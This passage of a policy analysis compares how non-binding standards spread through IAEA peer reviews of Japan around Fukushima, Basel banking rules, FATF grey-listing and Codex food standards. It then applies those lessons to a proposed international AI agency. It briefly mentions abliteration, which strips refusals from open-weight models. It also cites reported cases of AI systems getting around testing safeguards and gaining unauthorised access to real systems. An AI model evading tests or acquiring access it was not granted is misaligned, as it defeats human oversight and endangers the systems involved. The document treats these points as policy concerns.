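The reviewers also discussed severe accidents, meaning accidents worse than a plant's design assumes. Japan had no legal rules on them because officials considered the plants safe enough, and operators took precautions voluntarily. The reviewers described this plainly in their report, but their eighth suggestion was that NISA should "continue to develop" its approach. They did not include severe accidents among their five high-priority matters.

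The reviewers were harder on other points, writing that some companies had covered up incidents, that responsibilities among Japan's nuclear bodies seemed "intertwined", and that the country had usually not acted on lessons from events at foreign plants. They formally recommended that NISA make sure operators learned from foreign experience.

Some of the reviewers' advice to NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator at the time, looks bad in hindsight. They called its programme for managing its relationships, including those with industry, a good practice, and gave high priority to fostering frank and open relations with companies. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, investigators put the blame partly on collusion between regulators and the industry.

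The mission could not have found the most important error at Fukushima, because its job was to assess the regulator, not individual plants. The operator had designed the plant's defences for a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres, and the waves that hit it were over 14 metres high. But an IAEA expert team (2011) found that the regulator had never reviewed and approved the extra protection the operator added after 2002. A regulator with firm legal requirements for severe accidents would at least have had a reason to ask about that protection.

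Japan did little with some of the advice. After the accident, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan noted that the government had not applied for a follow-up, and it considered the scope of the 2007 review too limited. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, later said that the mission had raised problems with inspections but Japan never acted on them, according to the Associated Press's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016).

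Japan did not keep its rules up to date, even though its officials had influence over the IAEA's standards through seats on all four main drafting committees and the Commission on Safety Standards. Japan regarded the standards as a reference for its own rules, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a government inquiry published by the Cabinet Secretariat.

### Japan after the accident

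Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012 and invited another mission in January 2016. The reviewers found the new body independent and transparent, but they again criticised inspections, because rigid rules kept inspectors from moving freely around a plant or responding quickly to a problem. The team made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum.

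Japan responded quickly this time. Within days of the final report, the regulator's commissioners decided to give inspectors more discretion, Insurance Journal (2016) reported. Parliament changed the inspection law in 2017. In January 2020, a follow-up team found that Japan had carried out many of the recommendations, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the new inspection system came fully into force that April. The Nuclear Regulation Authority then revised further rules to address the follow-up team's points. Japan hosted another full mission in early 2026 and published the report a week after the IAEA sent it, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026).

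Reviewers raised the inspection problem twice, nine years apart, and the government changed the law only after the second time. Between the two reviews, Japan had a nuclear disaster, acquired a new regulator and needed to regain public trust. The reviewers identified what to change, but most of the pressure came from inside Japan. The 2016 mission still deserves some credit for the change to the inspection law, because Japan had tightened its requirements for plant operators after the accident but left that law mostly unchanged until the reviewers objected.

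### Invitations, politeness and the lack of a penalty

Critics of IRRS missions object that the host decides whether reviewers come and what they look at. Japan limited the 2007 mission to nuclear power plants and left out radiation protection. Lithuania says Belarus kept the choice of the Astravets site out of a later IAEA mission. Defenders reply that an invited team sees more. A regulator that asks for help will hand over its own list of weaknesses, as Türkiye's did, but would probably disclose as little as possible if the review were forced on it.

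The reply is persuasive for regulators that want to improve, but not for those that do not. After Fukushima, Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, proposed that international experts review some power plants chosen at random. Member states replaced this with voluntary reviews in the action plan they endorsed in September 2011.

The evidence from Japan suggests that reviewers' politeness is a more serious problem. The reviewers put much of the bad news in the report but labelled it too gently. A minister who read only the summary in 2007 would have learned that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework and that work was under way on its challenges. The IAEA's later history, *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, says that the mission commended Japan for updating its framework.

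The reviewers also belong to a small professional circle. Philippe Jamet gave the closing remarks in Tokyo in 2007 as an IAEA director, returned in 2011 as deputy leader of the expert team at Fukushima, and led the 2016 mission as a French regulator. Ian Grant, one of the ten reviewers in 2007, later helped run the UAE's regulator, which hosted its own mission. People who will meet again, possibly with the roles reversed, have reason to be kind to each other. They also have reason to care what the others think of their work, which is much of why peer review works.

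Peer reviewers can be frank when a host clearly wants them to be. In 2024 the IAEA invited ten foreign regulators to review how it regulates radiation in its own laboratories. They advised it to consider formal arrangements to protect its internal regulator's independence and to check whether that regulator had enough staff and money, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024).

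The IRRS does not penalize or rank countries. The Financial Action Task Force does publish lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. A similar IAEA list of weak regulators might push some governments to act, but a government that expected to appear on it would stop inviting missions. Without a list, pressure depends on others using the findings, as Ukraine's lenders and Lithuania's diplomats tried to do. Peer review by itself therefore gives a regulator that cares about its reputation among other regulators a fairly strong reason to adopt the standards, but has little effect on a government that does not care about that reputation.

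### What an AI review would examine

An international AI agency could review governments, developers or both. A review of governments would be closer to the IRRS. The reviewers could ask whether the responsible body can demand information from developers, whether it has enough specialists, and what happens after someone reports an accident. They could also ask for the file on the last model it tested. The file should show who chose the tests, what result would have caused concern, and whether anyone had the power to delay the release.

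Reviewers would raise the question of independence early. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government department that also promotes the country's AI industry, and its American counterpart belongs to the Commerce Department. NISA was in a similar position within Japan's economics ministry. The comparison is not entirely fair, because neither institute licenses models. But if either government turned its institute into a regulator, reviewers applying the IAEA's rule on independence would have to object or explain why AI is different.

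Many countries have no frontier AI regulator for a peer review to examine. The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) works because almost every state has a regulator for hospital X-rays, even if it has no reactor. In most countries, AI reviewers would find a ministry with a strategy document and perhaps a data protection authority. They could still recommend that the government create a responsible body, as IAEA missions do for new nuclear programmes.

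### Who could serve as peers

Nuclear reviewers don't have to come from countries with nuclear power. An Australian led the mission to the UAE and a Latvian served on the one to Turkey, though neither Australia nor Latvia has a power reactor. Someone who has run a small regulator well can judge whether another has clear powers and trained inspectors. By the same reasoning, an experienced regulator of medicines or aircraft could review much of how a government oversees AI.

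Judging the tests themselves requires rarer skills, mostly found among the developers and in a handful of government institutes. An agency that needed 16 reviewers from 15 countries, as the Turkish mission did, would have trouble finding them outside those organisations. Some reviewers would also have worked for the companies concerned, or would hope to work for them later.

The team that reviewed Turkey included a reviewer from Bangladesh, where the regulator was short of experienced staff. Reviewers learn by serving on missions, so an AI agency could mix experts with beginners and have more experts a few years later.

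### What governments and companies already submit to

Three existing AI arrangements each contain part of what an IRRS mission does.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Benchmark | Who checks | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing by the network of AI safety institutes | Methods for testing models | A shared set of tests, but no agreed standard | The institutes compare their results | Nine members in the 2025 exercise on AI agents |
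| OECD reporting framework | How organisations manage AI risks | The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct | Nobody verifies the answers | 20 organisations in the first round, in 2025 |
| UNESCO readiness assessment | A country's laws, institutions and skills | UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI | National experts working with UNESCO | More than 70 countries had begun or finished by 2025 |

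Joint testing most resembles a meeting of peers. In one exercise, institutes ran translated prompts in ten languages on two models that anyone can download, and compared how human and automated judges scored the answers. In a later exercise on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on problems with the tests than on the models' scores.

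This helps institutes agree on methods, which might eventually become a standard. It puts no pressure on a government to change its laws, because nobody assesses the government. The United States did not take part in the exercise on agents, although it helped found the network. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

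The OECD's framework applies to organisations that develop AI. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic answered its questionnaire in 2025, alongside Japanese telecommunications companies and some small firms. The answers are public, so a journalist or a competitor can compare them with what a company does. But the process resembles an IRRS self-assessment without the visit, since a company can describe its testing in general terms and nobody comes to observe it.

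UNESCO's readiness assessments come closest to showing that peer review can spread a non-binding AI text. A government volunteers, experts assess the country against a recommendation that UNESCO's members adopted, and their report proposes changes. Many governments take part, probably because they want the advice and do not feel threatened by a report on readiness. However, the assessments focus more on subjects such as education and data protection than on the training of frontier models. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

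### Whether secrecy would leave enough to see

Nuclear regulators also keep secrets, yet they accept reviewers from rival states. A recent mission to China included reviewers from the United States, Russia and Britain, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. This was possible because the reviewers examined how China regulates civilian plants, which does not require access to weapons programmes or to a reactor's commercial designs.

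An AI review could similarly be limited to procedures. Reviewers could find out whether a regulator can order a test, and whether it has ever done so, without access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. They could also confirm that someone ran a test on biological weapons before release without reading the questions in it.

Civilian and military uses are harder to separate for AI, because both involve the same models. A Chinese reviewer at an American institute, or an American reviewer at a Chinese one, would learn something valuable just from hearing which abilities the hosts worry about. Each government might therefore accept reviewers only from its allies. The British and American institutes could then review each other in detail, but this would do little to reassure China.

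A review confined to procedures would also repeat the main limitation of the 2007 mission to Japan. Those reviewers could see that rules on severe accidents were missing, but they did not examine whether the flood defences at any plant were high enough. A team reviewing an AI institute could similarly confirm that it tests every major model but miss that the tests are too easy.

The agency could avoid part of this problem by testing the institutes themselves. Drinking-water laboratories regularly receive samples whose contents the test organisers know, and have to report what they find. An AI agency could likewise take an openly available model, train a hidden flaw into it and send it to every institute that agreed to take part. An institute that missed the flaw would learn that its methods were inadequate, and nobody would have to reveal a secret model or a classified test. However, the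 agency would have to design a new flaw each time, and a model that is safe to share would be less capable than the ones that worry governments most.

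## Tests from banking, money laundering and food safety

In nuclear safety, the reasons for adopting international standards tend to arise together, around the time of a country's first reactor. Banking, money laundering and food safety also have non-binding international standards, but states adopt them for different combinations of reasons. In two of these fields, one reason also became much stronger on a known date, so each field can be compared before and after the change.

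### Bank capital rules outside the Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from the largest financial centres, writes standards on how much capital banks should have. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The committee's first capital standard, Basel I, was meant for banks that operate internationally. In 1988 it set the minimum at 8 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Countries outside the committee had little influence on the text and no duty to apply it, yet by 2005 more than 120 countries were applying it, according to *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017).

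Basel II followed in 2004 and Basel III from 2010. Jones and Zeitz divided them into 18 components and used surveys of regulators to track their adoption in 100 jurisdictions outside the committee. By 2015, 71 jurisdictions reported applying at least one of Basel II's ten components, but the average across all 100 was only three or four. *Basel standards and developing countries*, an article about the same research, counts 81 jurisdictions that had taken some step towards Basel III, but the average was 1.3 of its eight components.

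The surveys were voluntary and nobody checked the answers. Regulators that had adopted the standards were probably more likely to reply, so the true figures may be even lower. The data are also rough. *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019) reports that Madagascar had adopted one component of Basel II by 2008, but in the 2015 survey Madagascar said it had taken no steps.

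Many countries had little use for the later Basel standards. Under Basel I, a bank that lends a company $100 million needs $8 million of capital for the loan. Under Basel II's standard method, it needs only $1.6 million if the company has a top credit rating, because the loan is weighted at 20 per cent, but still $8 million if the company is unrated. Where hardly any company has a rating, the new method requires almost the same capital as the old one, but the regulator has to master more than 300 pages of rules instead of 30.

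Some of the standards were also less strict than the rules poorer countries already had. More than a third of African regulators required more capital than either Basel II or Basel III. In a 2011 World Bank survey, only 15 per cent of regulators outside the committee said Basel II had significantly affected how much capital their banks held.

### Why regulators adopted rules that fitted badly

Access to foreign markets was one reason states adopted the Basel banking standards. When a bank wants to open a branch abroad, the host regulator may first check whether the bank's home country follows the standards. If it doesn't, the host can insist on a separate subsidiary, which costs more to run because the bank cannot move money freely between the subsidiary and its parent. South Korea and Taiwan adopted Basel I in the 1990s largely to help their banks expand. An Indian central banker said in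 2015 that departing from global standards would hurt the country's banks both in reputation and in practice.

Governments also adopted the rules to impress investors. In *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), a book with case studies of eleven countries and regions, Jones found strong reputational and competitive incentives to follow the standards. A policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative lists signalling to international investors first among the reasons for adoption and concludes that regulators adopted Basel rules even when they did not suit local conditions. A politician who wants foreign capital can announce Basel III in a sentence that any investor understands, but would need much longer to explain a domestic rule, even one that worked better.

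After the Asian financial crises of the late 1990s, the IMF and the World Bank also promoted the standards through their assessments of countries' financial systems. Walter points out in *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response* that the standards remained voluntary, which sharply limited what the lenders could enforce. Their advice could still matter a great deal to a country that needed their money. In 2015 the West African Monetary Union reported no steps towards Basel II. Its central bank introduced Basel II and III soon afterwards, and the chapter on it in Jones's book stresses pressure from the IMF. The union's banking commission had earlier lacked the power to make banks correct violations.

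Borrowed expertise played a larger part in this pattern of adoption than Jones and Zeitz's word for it, "shallow", might suggest. A regulator that wants expertise should adopt only what it can use, and many did. Most allowed only the simpler methods of measuring risk. Only 19 of the 100 jurisdictions let banks use their own models, which supervisors need very skilled staff to check. That number stopped growing after 2010, since by then the financial crisis had discredited such models. Ethiopia, short of staff and money, stayed with Basel I. This looks more like careful selection than imitation, although a World Bank report found that some small and poor countries had adopted rules too complex for their needs.

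Jones and Zeitz studied published rules and drew no conclusions about practice, so the amount of mock compliance is uncertain. Jones's book includes a clear case of it in Angola. In Malaysia and Thailand, powerful family-owned banks resisted rules that would have revealed how much they lent to their owners' other businesses. But a regulator that openly reports adopting four components out of ten is not engaging in mock compliance. Banking regulators can easily admit partial adoption because nobody publishes a list of countries that fall short.

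### How the FATF reviews and lists countries

Such a list exists for money laundering. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop drug money from passing through banks, and added terrorist financing to its remit after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It has about 40 members and no power to make law. Its 40 recommendations to governments include making banks check who their customers are. Nine regional bodies commit other countries to the same recommendations, so the system covers more than 200 economies, according to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022).

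Roughly every ten years, a team of foreign experts evaluates each country. The team rates the country's laws against every recommendation, from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and separately judges how well the system works. Unlike an IRRS mission, the evaluation doesn't require an invitation from the country. A country with too many failing ratings gets some time to improve, and the FATF may name it publicly if it does too little.

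The FATF publishes two lists three times a year. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix their weaknesses within an agreed time, and FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) says they face closer monitoring in the meantime. The grey list does not restrict any transaction. For countries on the "black list", where Iran and North Korea are near-permanent entries, the FATF can also call on governments to take protective measures.

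According to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*, 87 countries have been on the lists. Almost all of those listed in mid-2025 were in the Global South. Zerden notes that at least eighteen official American allies have appeared on the grey list, so the choice doesn't depend only on who is friendly with Washington.

### What happened to the law after 2010

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and a 2021 book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse argued that banks turn the list into a punishment. Regulators fine banks that fail to examine risky customers, but it is hard to tell which customers are risky, so banks use the list as a simple signal. They ask more questions about payments from a listed country, charge more for them or stop handling them. Local banks then lobby their own government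 to pass the laws that will get the country off the list, as they did in Thailand and the Philippines.

Morse gave the main results on legislation in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. In 2009, about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism. The present version of the list began in February 2010, and six years later more than 100 countries had such laws. Almost every listed country adopted one within five years, compared with about a quarter of the others over a similar period. The listed countries overtook the others even though none of them had a strong law in 2009, when about 20 per cent of the others did. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, moved more slowly than many listed countries.

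Countries on the grey list have by definition promised to reform, so some of the difference may reflect governments that were already willing to act. That explains the timing less well. In 2001 a binding UN Security Council resolution required every member state to make terrorist financing a crime. Political support was at its height, and the FATF was already reviewing countries. Together, these pressures had produced about 20 strong laws by 2009. The G20 group of large economies also helped the new list by asking the FATF in 2009 to strengthen its reviews. Even so, the comparison suggests that reviewing countries and then naming the worst of them changed far more laws than either reviews or a legal duty had done.

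### Whether banks really punished listed countries

The evidence on lending is less clear than the evidence on laws. Morse examined quarterly figures for cross-border lending between banks from 2010 to 2015 and found that it fell by about 14 per cent when a country was listed. But that estimate covered only ten listed countries because data on the others were incomplete. Without the economic control variables that caused the gaps, the analysis covers all 47 listed countries and 88 that were never listed, but the estimated fall is only 2 or 3 per cent and could be due to chance.

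Newer work supports Morse. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, combined several kinds of financial data with the exact dates of FATF announcements and found that grey-listing cut the money flowing into a country by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of its quarterly GDP. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss when they left the list. The damage was concentrated in developing and emerging economies and in those most open to trade, so an average across all listed countries could easily hide it.

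The dispute matters less than it seems to for the adoption of laws, because a finance minister has to decide before anyone knows how foreign banks will react. Many officials and local bankers expected the worst, so commercial pressure can work through fear of a loss that turns out to be small. The size of the real effect still matters, partly because this pressure would probably weaken if governments came to believe that a listing was harmless.

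The harm also extended to people who were not suspected of wrongdoing. Morse described Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks to choose from and now have one. Some of that decline has other causes, including Basel III's capital requirements.

### Laws that their adopters did not believe in

The political scientist J. C. Sharman studied the same standards in developing countries before the current list existed. In a 2008 article on power and discourse in the spread of anti-money-laundering policy, Sharman asked why such different states had adopted nearly identical rules. Officials had little evidence that the rules reduced crime, and many doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Sharman argued that some governments gave in to threats of blacklisting, some copied respectable states, and others feared losing business to rival financial centres with better reputations.

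Money laundering is therefore an unusually clear case of states adopting standards for reasons other than gaining expertise. Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu all built specialised financial intelligence units. Small islands with little financial crime gained some knowledge from the recommendations, but they wouldn't have built such units just to get it.

Mock compliance is widespread, including in rich countries. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 per cent of states fully or largely meet the FATF's rule that laundering must be a crime. Yet leaked records showed Swiss bankers at HSBC helping clients hide about €180 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers revealed that banks and law firms around the world routinely broke the rules. In field experiments, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman posed as clients, some of them obviously suspicious,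 and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. Many firms were willing to help without proper proof of identity, and those in rich countries were less careful than those in tax havens.

The last finding suggests that outside pressure can produce more than paperwork, since the tax havens had been under the most pressure and their firms behaved better. As Zerden points out, Morse did not test whether the laws reduce money laundering. Morse called this a crucial question for further research.

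### Food standards before and after 1995

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in the early 1960s, writes food standards, including ones on additives, labels and pesticide residues. Nearly every country is a member. Its expert committees study how much of a chemical people can safely eat, which few small countries could do for themselves. This expertise gave countries a strong reason to use Codex standards from the beginning. Codex had no list of bad performers and no missions to inspect regulators, and until 1995 its standards carried little weight in any court.

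In the early decades of Codex, a government could formally notify the commission that it accepted a standard. Full acceptance meant it would let food that met the standard be sold freely and keep out food that did not. Governments were slow to send these notices. The record of notices understates the influence of Codex, because a ministry could copy a residue limit into its own rules without telling anyone, and had good reason to avoid the formal commitment.

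The WTO's presumptions in favour of measures that follow international standards took effect when it opened in 1995. Its food safety agreement names Codex as a source of those standards and requires members to base their rules on them unless they can justify something different. Codex standards, which governments had been free to ignore, could now affect the outcome of a trade dispute.

The first effect was that governments fought hard over the drafting, because they expected the text to have consequences. The United States wanted Codex to set residue limits for growth hormones in beef, which the European Community banned. In 1991 a majority of the commission voted against such limits. In July 1995, six months after the WTO opened, it adopted them by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. In 2012 the commission approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to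 67.

A dispute over sardines shows how an old standard gained force once a tribunal could apply it. In 1978 Codex adopted a standard that allowed about twenty species besides the European one to be sold as sardines, with a word such as "Pacific" in front. In 1989 the European Community nevertheless reserved the name for the European species. Peru, which catches a different species, challenged the rule at the WTO and won in 2002 on the basis of the Codex standard. The European Union changed its rule the following year.

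Legal pressure had limits, though. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after losing at the WTO in 1998, and accepted American retaliation against about $117 million of its exports a year, because European consumers did not want the beef. A rich government with strong domestic support can keep its rules after losing such a case. Most countries would find that harder, and a small one may adopt the Codex limit simply to avoid an argument with a large exporter.

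The rise in adoption after 1995 is difficult to measure. The commission abolished the formal acceptance procedure in 2005, so formal acceptances can no longer be counted. WTO members are obliged to notify each other of new food rules only when a rule differs from the international standard or no standard exists. A country that copies Codex exactly may therefore not appear in the records. Food trade also grew in these years, and European supermarkets began to demand private certificates from farms, so not every change in food law after 1995 was due to the WTO.

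As the supermarkets' demands show, commercial pressure often pushes exporters to meet standards other than Codex. A Kenyan farmer who exports beans to Europe has to meet the European residue limit, which may be far stricter than the Codex one. Kenya could therefore adopt every Codex standard without exporting any more to Europe.

Nobody rates countries on how well they apply food standards, so there is no figure for mock compliance comparable to the 96 per cent for money laundering. The legal incentive still allows mock compliance, because a WTO panel examines measures that affect imports. A country can defend its residue limit even if no inspector tests the vegetables in its own markets, as long as it does not single out foreign goods.

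### How strong the drivers were

| | Basel II and III outside the committee | FATF standards since 2010 | Codex before 1995 | Codex since 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed expertise | Moderate; many parts too complex to use | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Legitimacy | Strong, mainly with investors | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Legal defence | Nearly absent | Nearly absent | Nearly absent | Strong |
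| Commercial pressure | Strong where banks operate abroad | Very strong, or widely feared | Weak | Mixed; buyers often want stricter rules |
| Peer review | Some, through IMF and World Bank assessments | Strong, with public lists | Absent | Absent |
| Adoption | Wide but partial | Nearly universal | Few formal acceptances, unknown informal use | Probably wider, but not measured |
| Mock compliance | Some clear cases | Widespread | Unknown | Unknown |

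The ratings in the table are judgements, and another reader could move several of them by a step. Changes within a field are better evidence than differences between fields, because the subject and most of the people stay the same. For example, after the FATF introduced its current list in 2010, strong laws on terrorist financing spread about as fast as any laws in international politics. Governments that had largely ignored Codex standards began to contest their wording when trade law gave the standards legal weight in 1995 and, in the sardine case, to change their own rules.

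Commercial pressure therefore seems to get standards into national law fastest, at least when banks and investors can see from a public review whom to avoid. Peer review alone seems much weaker. The FATF's earlier reviews had modest results over many years, and the IAEA's missions, which publish no ranking, resemble those reviews more than the FATF's present system. But commercial pressure also left the largest gap between law and practice. Regulators who wanted the knowledge in the Basel standards adopted fewer parts of them, but those parts were more likely to be useful.

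Legitimacy is the hardest motive to isolate. Governments adopted Basel rules to look respectable, but mostly to investors and foreign regulators, who could reward them with money and market access. A separate effect of respectability would show up in countries that wanted neither, but there are few of those. The best evidence here is Sharman's account of officials who copied rules they doubted because respectable states had them.

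Three fields are too few to settle the ranking of the drivers. Five drivers, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only four columns. The measure of adoption also differs by field, so "wide" in banking and "nearly universal" in money laundering are not directly comparable. The two informative dates both coincided with other changes, such as the G20's support for tougher reviews and the growth of the food trade.

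In all three fields, outsiders also have regular chances to put pressure on a country, which they mostly lack in nuclear safety. Money and food cross borders every day, and a foreign bank or customs officer can easily hold up a single payment or shipment. Outsiders can refuse to sell a reactor to a country with an understaffed nuclear regulator, but once the plant is running, they would have far less to withhold in response to a public list of weak regulators than banks have in response to the FATF's list.

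## Which states would need to adopt AI standards, and what they have adopted so far

A nuclear reactor mainly endangers the country that builds it, so it matters a great deal whether countries new to nuclear power, such as Bangladesh, adopt the IAEA's standards.

A few companies train the most capable AI models, and people use them almost everywhere. According to Clingendael (2026), a Dutch research institute, the United States and China dominate frontier models, computing power and applications. Bangladesh, for example, could adopt every standard an AI agency published without changing how anyone trains the models that Bangladeshis use.

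A developer state is one where companies train frontier models, and a user state is one whose people and organisations rely on models from elsewhere. Developer states use AI too, but they can regulate things that user states cannot.

### What each group could achieve

| What a standard might require | Which states could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards during training and while the developer uses a model internally | Developer states |
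| Protection of a model against theft | Developer states, and any state that hosts the data centre |
| Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Developer states for all customers; user states only by closing their own markets |
| Tests in local languages, hospitals and banks | Mainly user states |
| Reports of accidents | Both, since the harm may appear in one country and its cause in another |

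When a developer state makes a company fix a fault before release, it protects customers in every other country, including those whose governments did nothing. User states lack this power. In November 2026, for example, several American companies promised in a declaration in Paris to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Sierra Leone's president signed the same declaration but has no way to send an inspector to check whether the companies have kept their promise.

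A well-tested model can still do harm if a hospital relies on it for a diagnosis it cannot make, or a bank lets it move money without limits. The developer's government is unlikely to notice either mistake, so states where the model is used would also need to adopt standards for its use.

A hypothetical example compares adoption by states that develop AI with adoption by states that use it. Suppose AI causes 100 units of harm a year, half from faults in the models and half from careless use. American developers supply 60 per cent of the models in use, and a standard halves the harm that the adopting state controls. If the United States applied the standard to its developers, harm would fall by 15 units. User states accounting for 60 per cent of the world's AI use would have to apply the standard to careless use to achieve the same reduction. But if a third of American companies' customers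 switched to equally faulty models from developers outside the standard, the reduction from American adoption would fall from 15 units to 10.

State secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that Dutch users lost access, along with everyone else, when American export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. According to NL Digital Government, the Dutch AI strategy addresses such dependence by seeking both to rely less on others and to strengthen international norms and standards. These aims could eventually conflict, because a government with its own frontier developer has more to lose from a strict standard.

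### Whether more states are becoming developers

The division between states that develop AI and states that only use it may not last. The Dutch government (2026) announced in September that France and the Netherlands want to "double down" on European development of frontier models. Canada, Germany, Italy and Britain all have AI companies, although none leads the field.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make it even harder to distinguish states that develop AI from states that use it. A small firm in a user state can retrain such a model or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, a technique known as abliteration. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones, so a rule that covers only the original developers would miss many capable systems within a year.

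Falling costs have a similar effect. Suppose the cost of matching a particular model drops by 80 per cent a year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $8 million in three years, which a university or a mid-sized company could afford.

Belfield (2024) argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the largest training runs were becoming too demanding for almost anyone to carry out. By 2030, a single run might need tens of millions of advanced chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. On that forecast, international rules could focus on the world's five to ten biggest companies.

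Both trends can continue at once, since training the newest model can become more expensive while matching last year's becomes cheap. How many states need to adopt a standard therefore depends on the danger. Only a few could host the first system able to automate most AI research. But a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, and every year more countries will contain someone who can build one. Adoption by the United States and China is thus the most urgent, but a standard adopted only by those two would cover less of the pathogen risk over time.

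### The record of the existing instruments

States already have four sets of voluntary AI texts to adopt, and they have signed up to most of them readily.

| Instrument | Who adheres | Who stayed out | Clearest trace in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | 42 states at first; 47 adherents by 2024, counting the EU | China and Russia, though both endorsed similar G20 principles | The definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act |
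| UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI (2021) | All 193 members at the time | The United States and Israel, which were not members | A few national policies and bills, such as Chile's |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Companies, through certification | States do not sign it | A legal defence in Colorado, since repealed |
| Summit commitments (2023 to 2026) | 28 states and the EU in 2023; more than 80 states in 2026 | China in 2024; the United States and Britain in 2025 | State laws that make large American developers publish safety frameworks |

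The OECD's AI principles have had their clearest effect on vocabulary. In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, and the EU used very similar words in its AI Act the following year. Most EU members belong to the OECD, so they were borrowing from a text they had helped to write. A shared definition is useful to a company that sells in many countries, but it doesn't require anyone to make a system safer. The OECD also keeps a database of more than a thousand national AI policies, but the database doesn't show that the principles prompted them.

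UNESCO's recommendation is more specific in places. Its members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China joined that consensus and still runs one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems. The EU banned some forms of social scoring, but the European Commission had proposed the ban in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members adopted the recommendation. The recommendation more plausibly influenced Chile, which went through UNESCO's readiness assessment and then, in May 2024, updated its AI policy and sent a bill to its congress. However, the bill sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's law does, so Chile was also borrowing from the EU.

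ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and regular risk assessments. Auditors certify companies against it, and Microsoft and Anthropic both hold certificates. American and Chinese experts sit on the committee responsible for the standard, and China issued a national version in 2024. OpenAI also takes part in the committee's work, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The standard was easier for both countries to accept because it sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. A company that only buys AI systems can earn the same certificate as one that trains them.

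The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the United States, China and 26 other countries agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. China did not sign the ministerial statement in Seoul in May 2024. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, which China accepted. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, which contained only voluntary measures. The two countries have therefore joined the same agreement only when they had to do very little under it.

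The companies' promises in Seoul had more effect. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks describing which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. Four more joined later. In 2025 California made such frameworks mandatory for the largest developers, and New York passed a similar law. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) reports that Illinois has more recently advanced its own legislation. OpenAI lists these state laws among the building blocks of a future federal framework, along with the companies' earlier promises to the White House and their signatures on the EU's code of practice.

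This is the best example so far of a voluntary AI commitment that became law, and it happened in a developer state. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the laws mostly required leading companies to do what they were already doing, which is the kind of easy commitment Downs and colleagues warned about. The laws still have some value, because a company that falls behind a competitor can drop a promise on its own but would need a legislature to remove a legal duty. The summit's contribution is also unclear, since the California legislators could have copied the companies' frameworks directly.

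### The September call and the Paris Declaration

In September 2026 a group of governments asked for more than voluntary promises. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it when it appeared on 21 September. They cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and they made three requests:

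- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

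The third request resembles the hypothetical agency but adds verification. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), 21 countries had signed by the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. About 30 countries had signed by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

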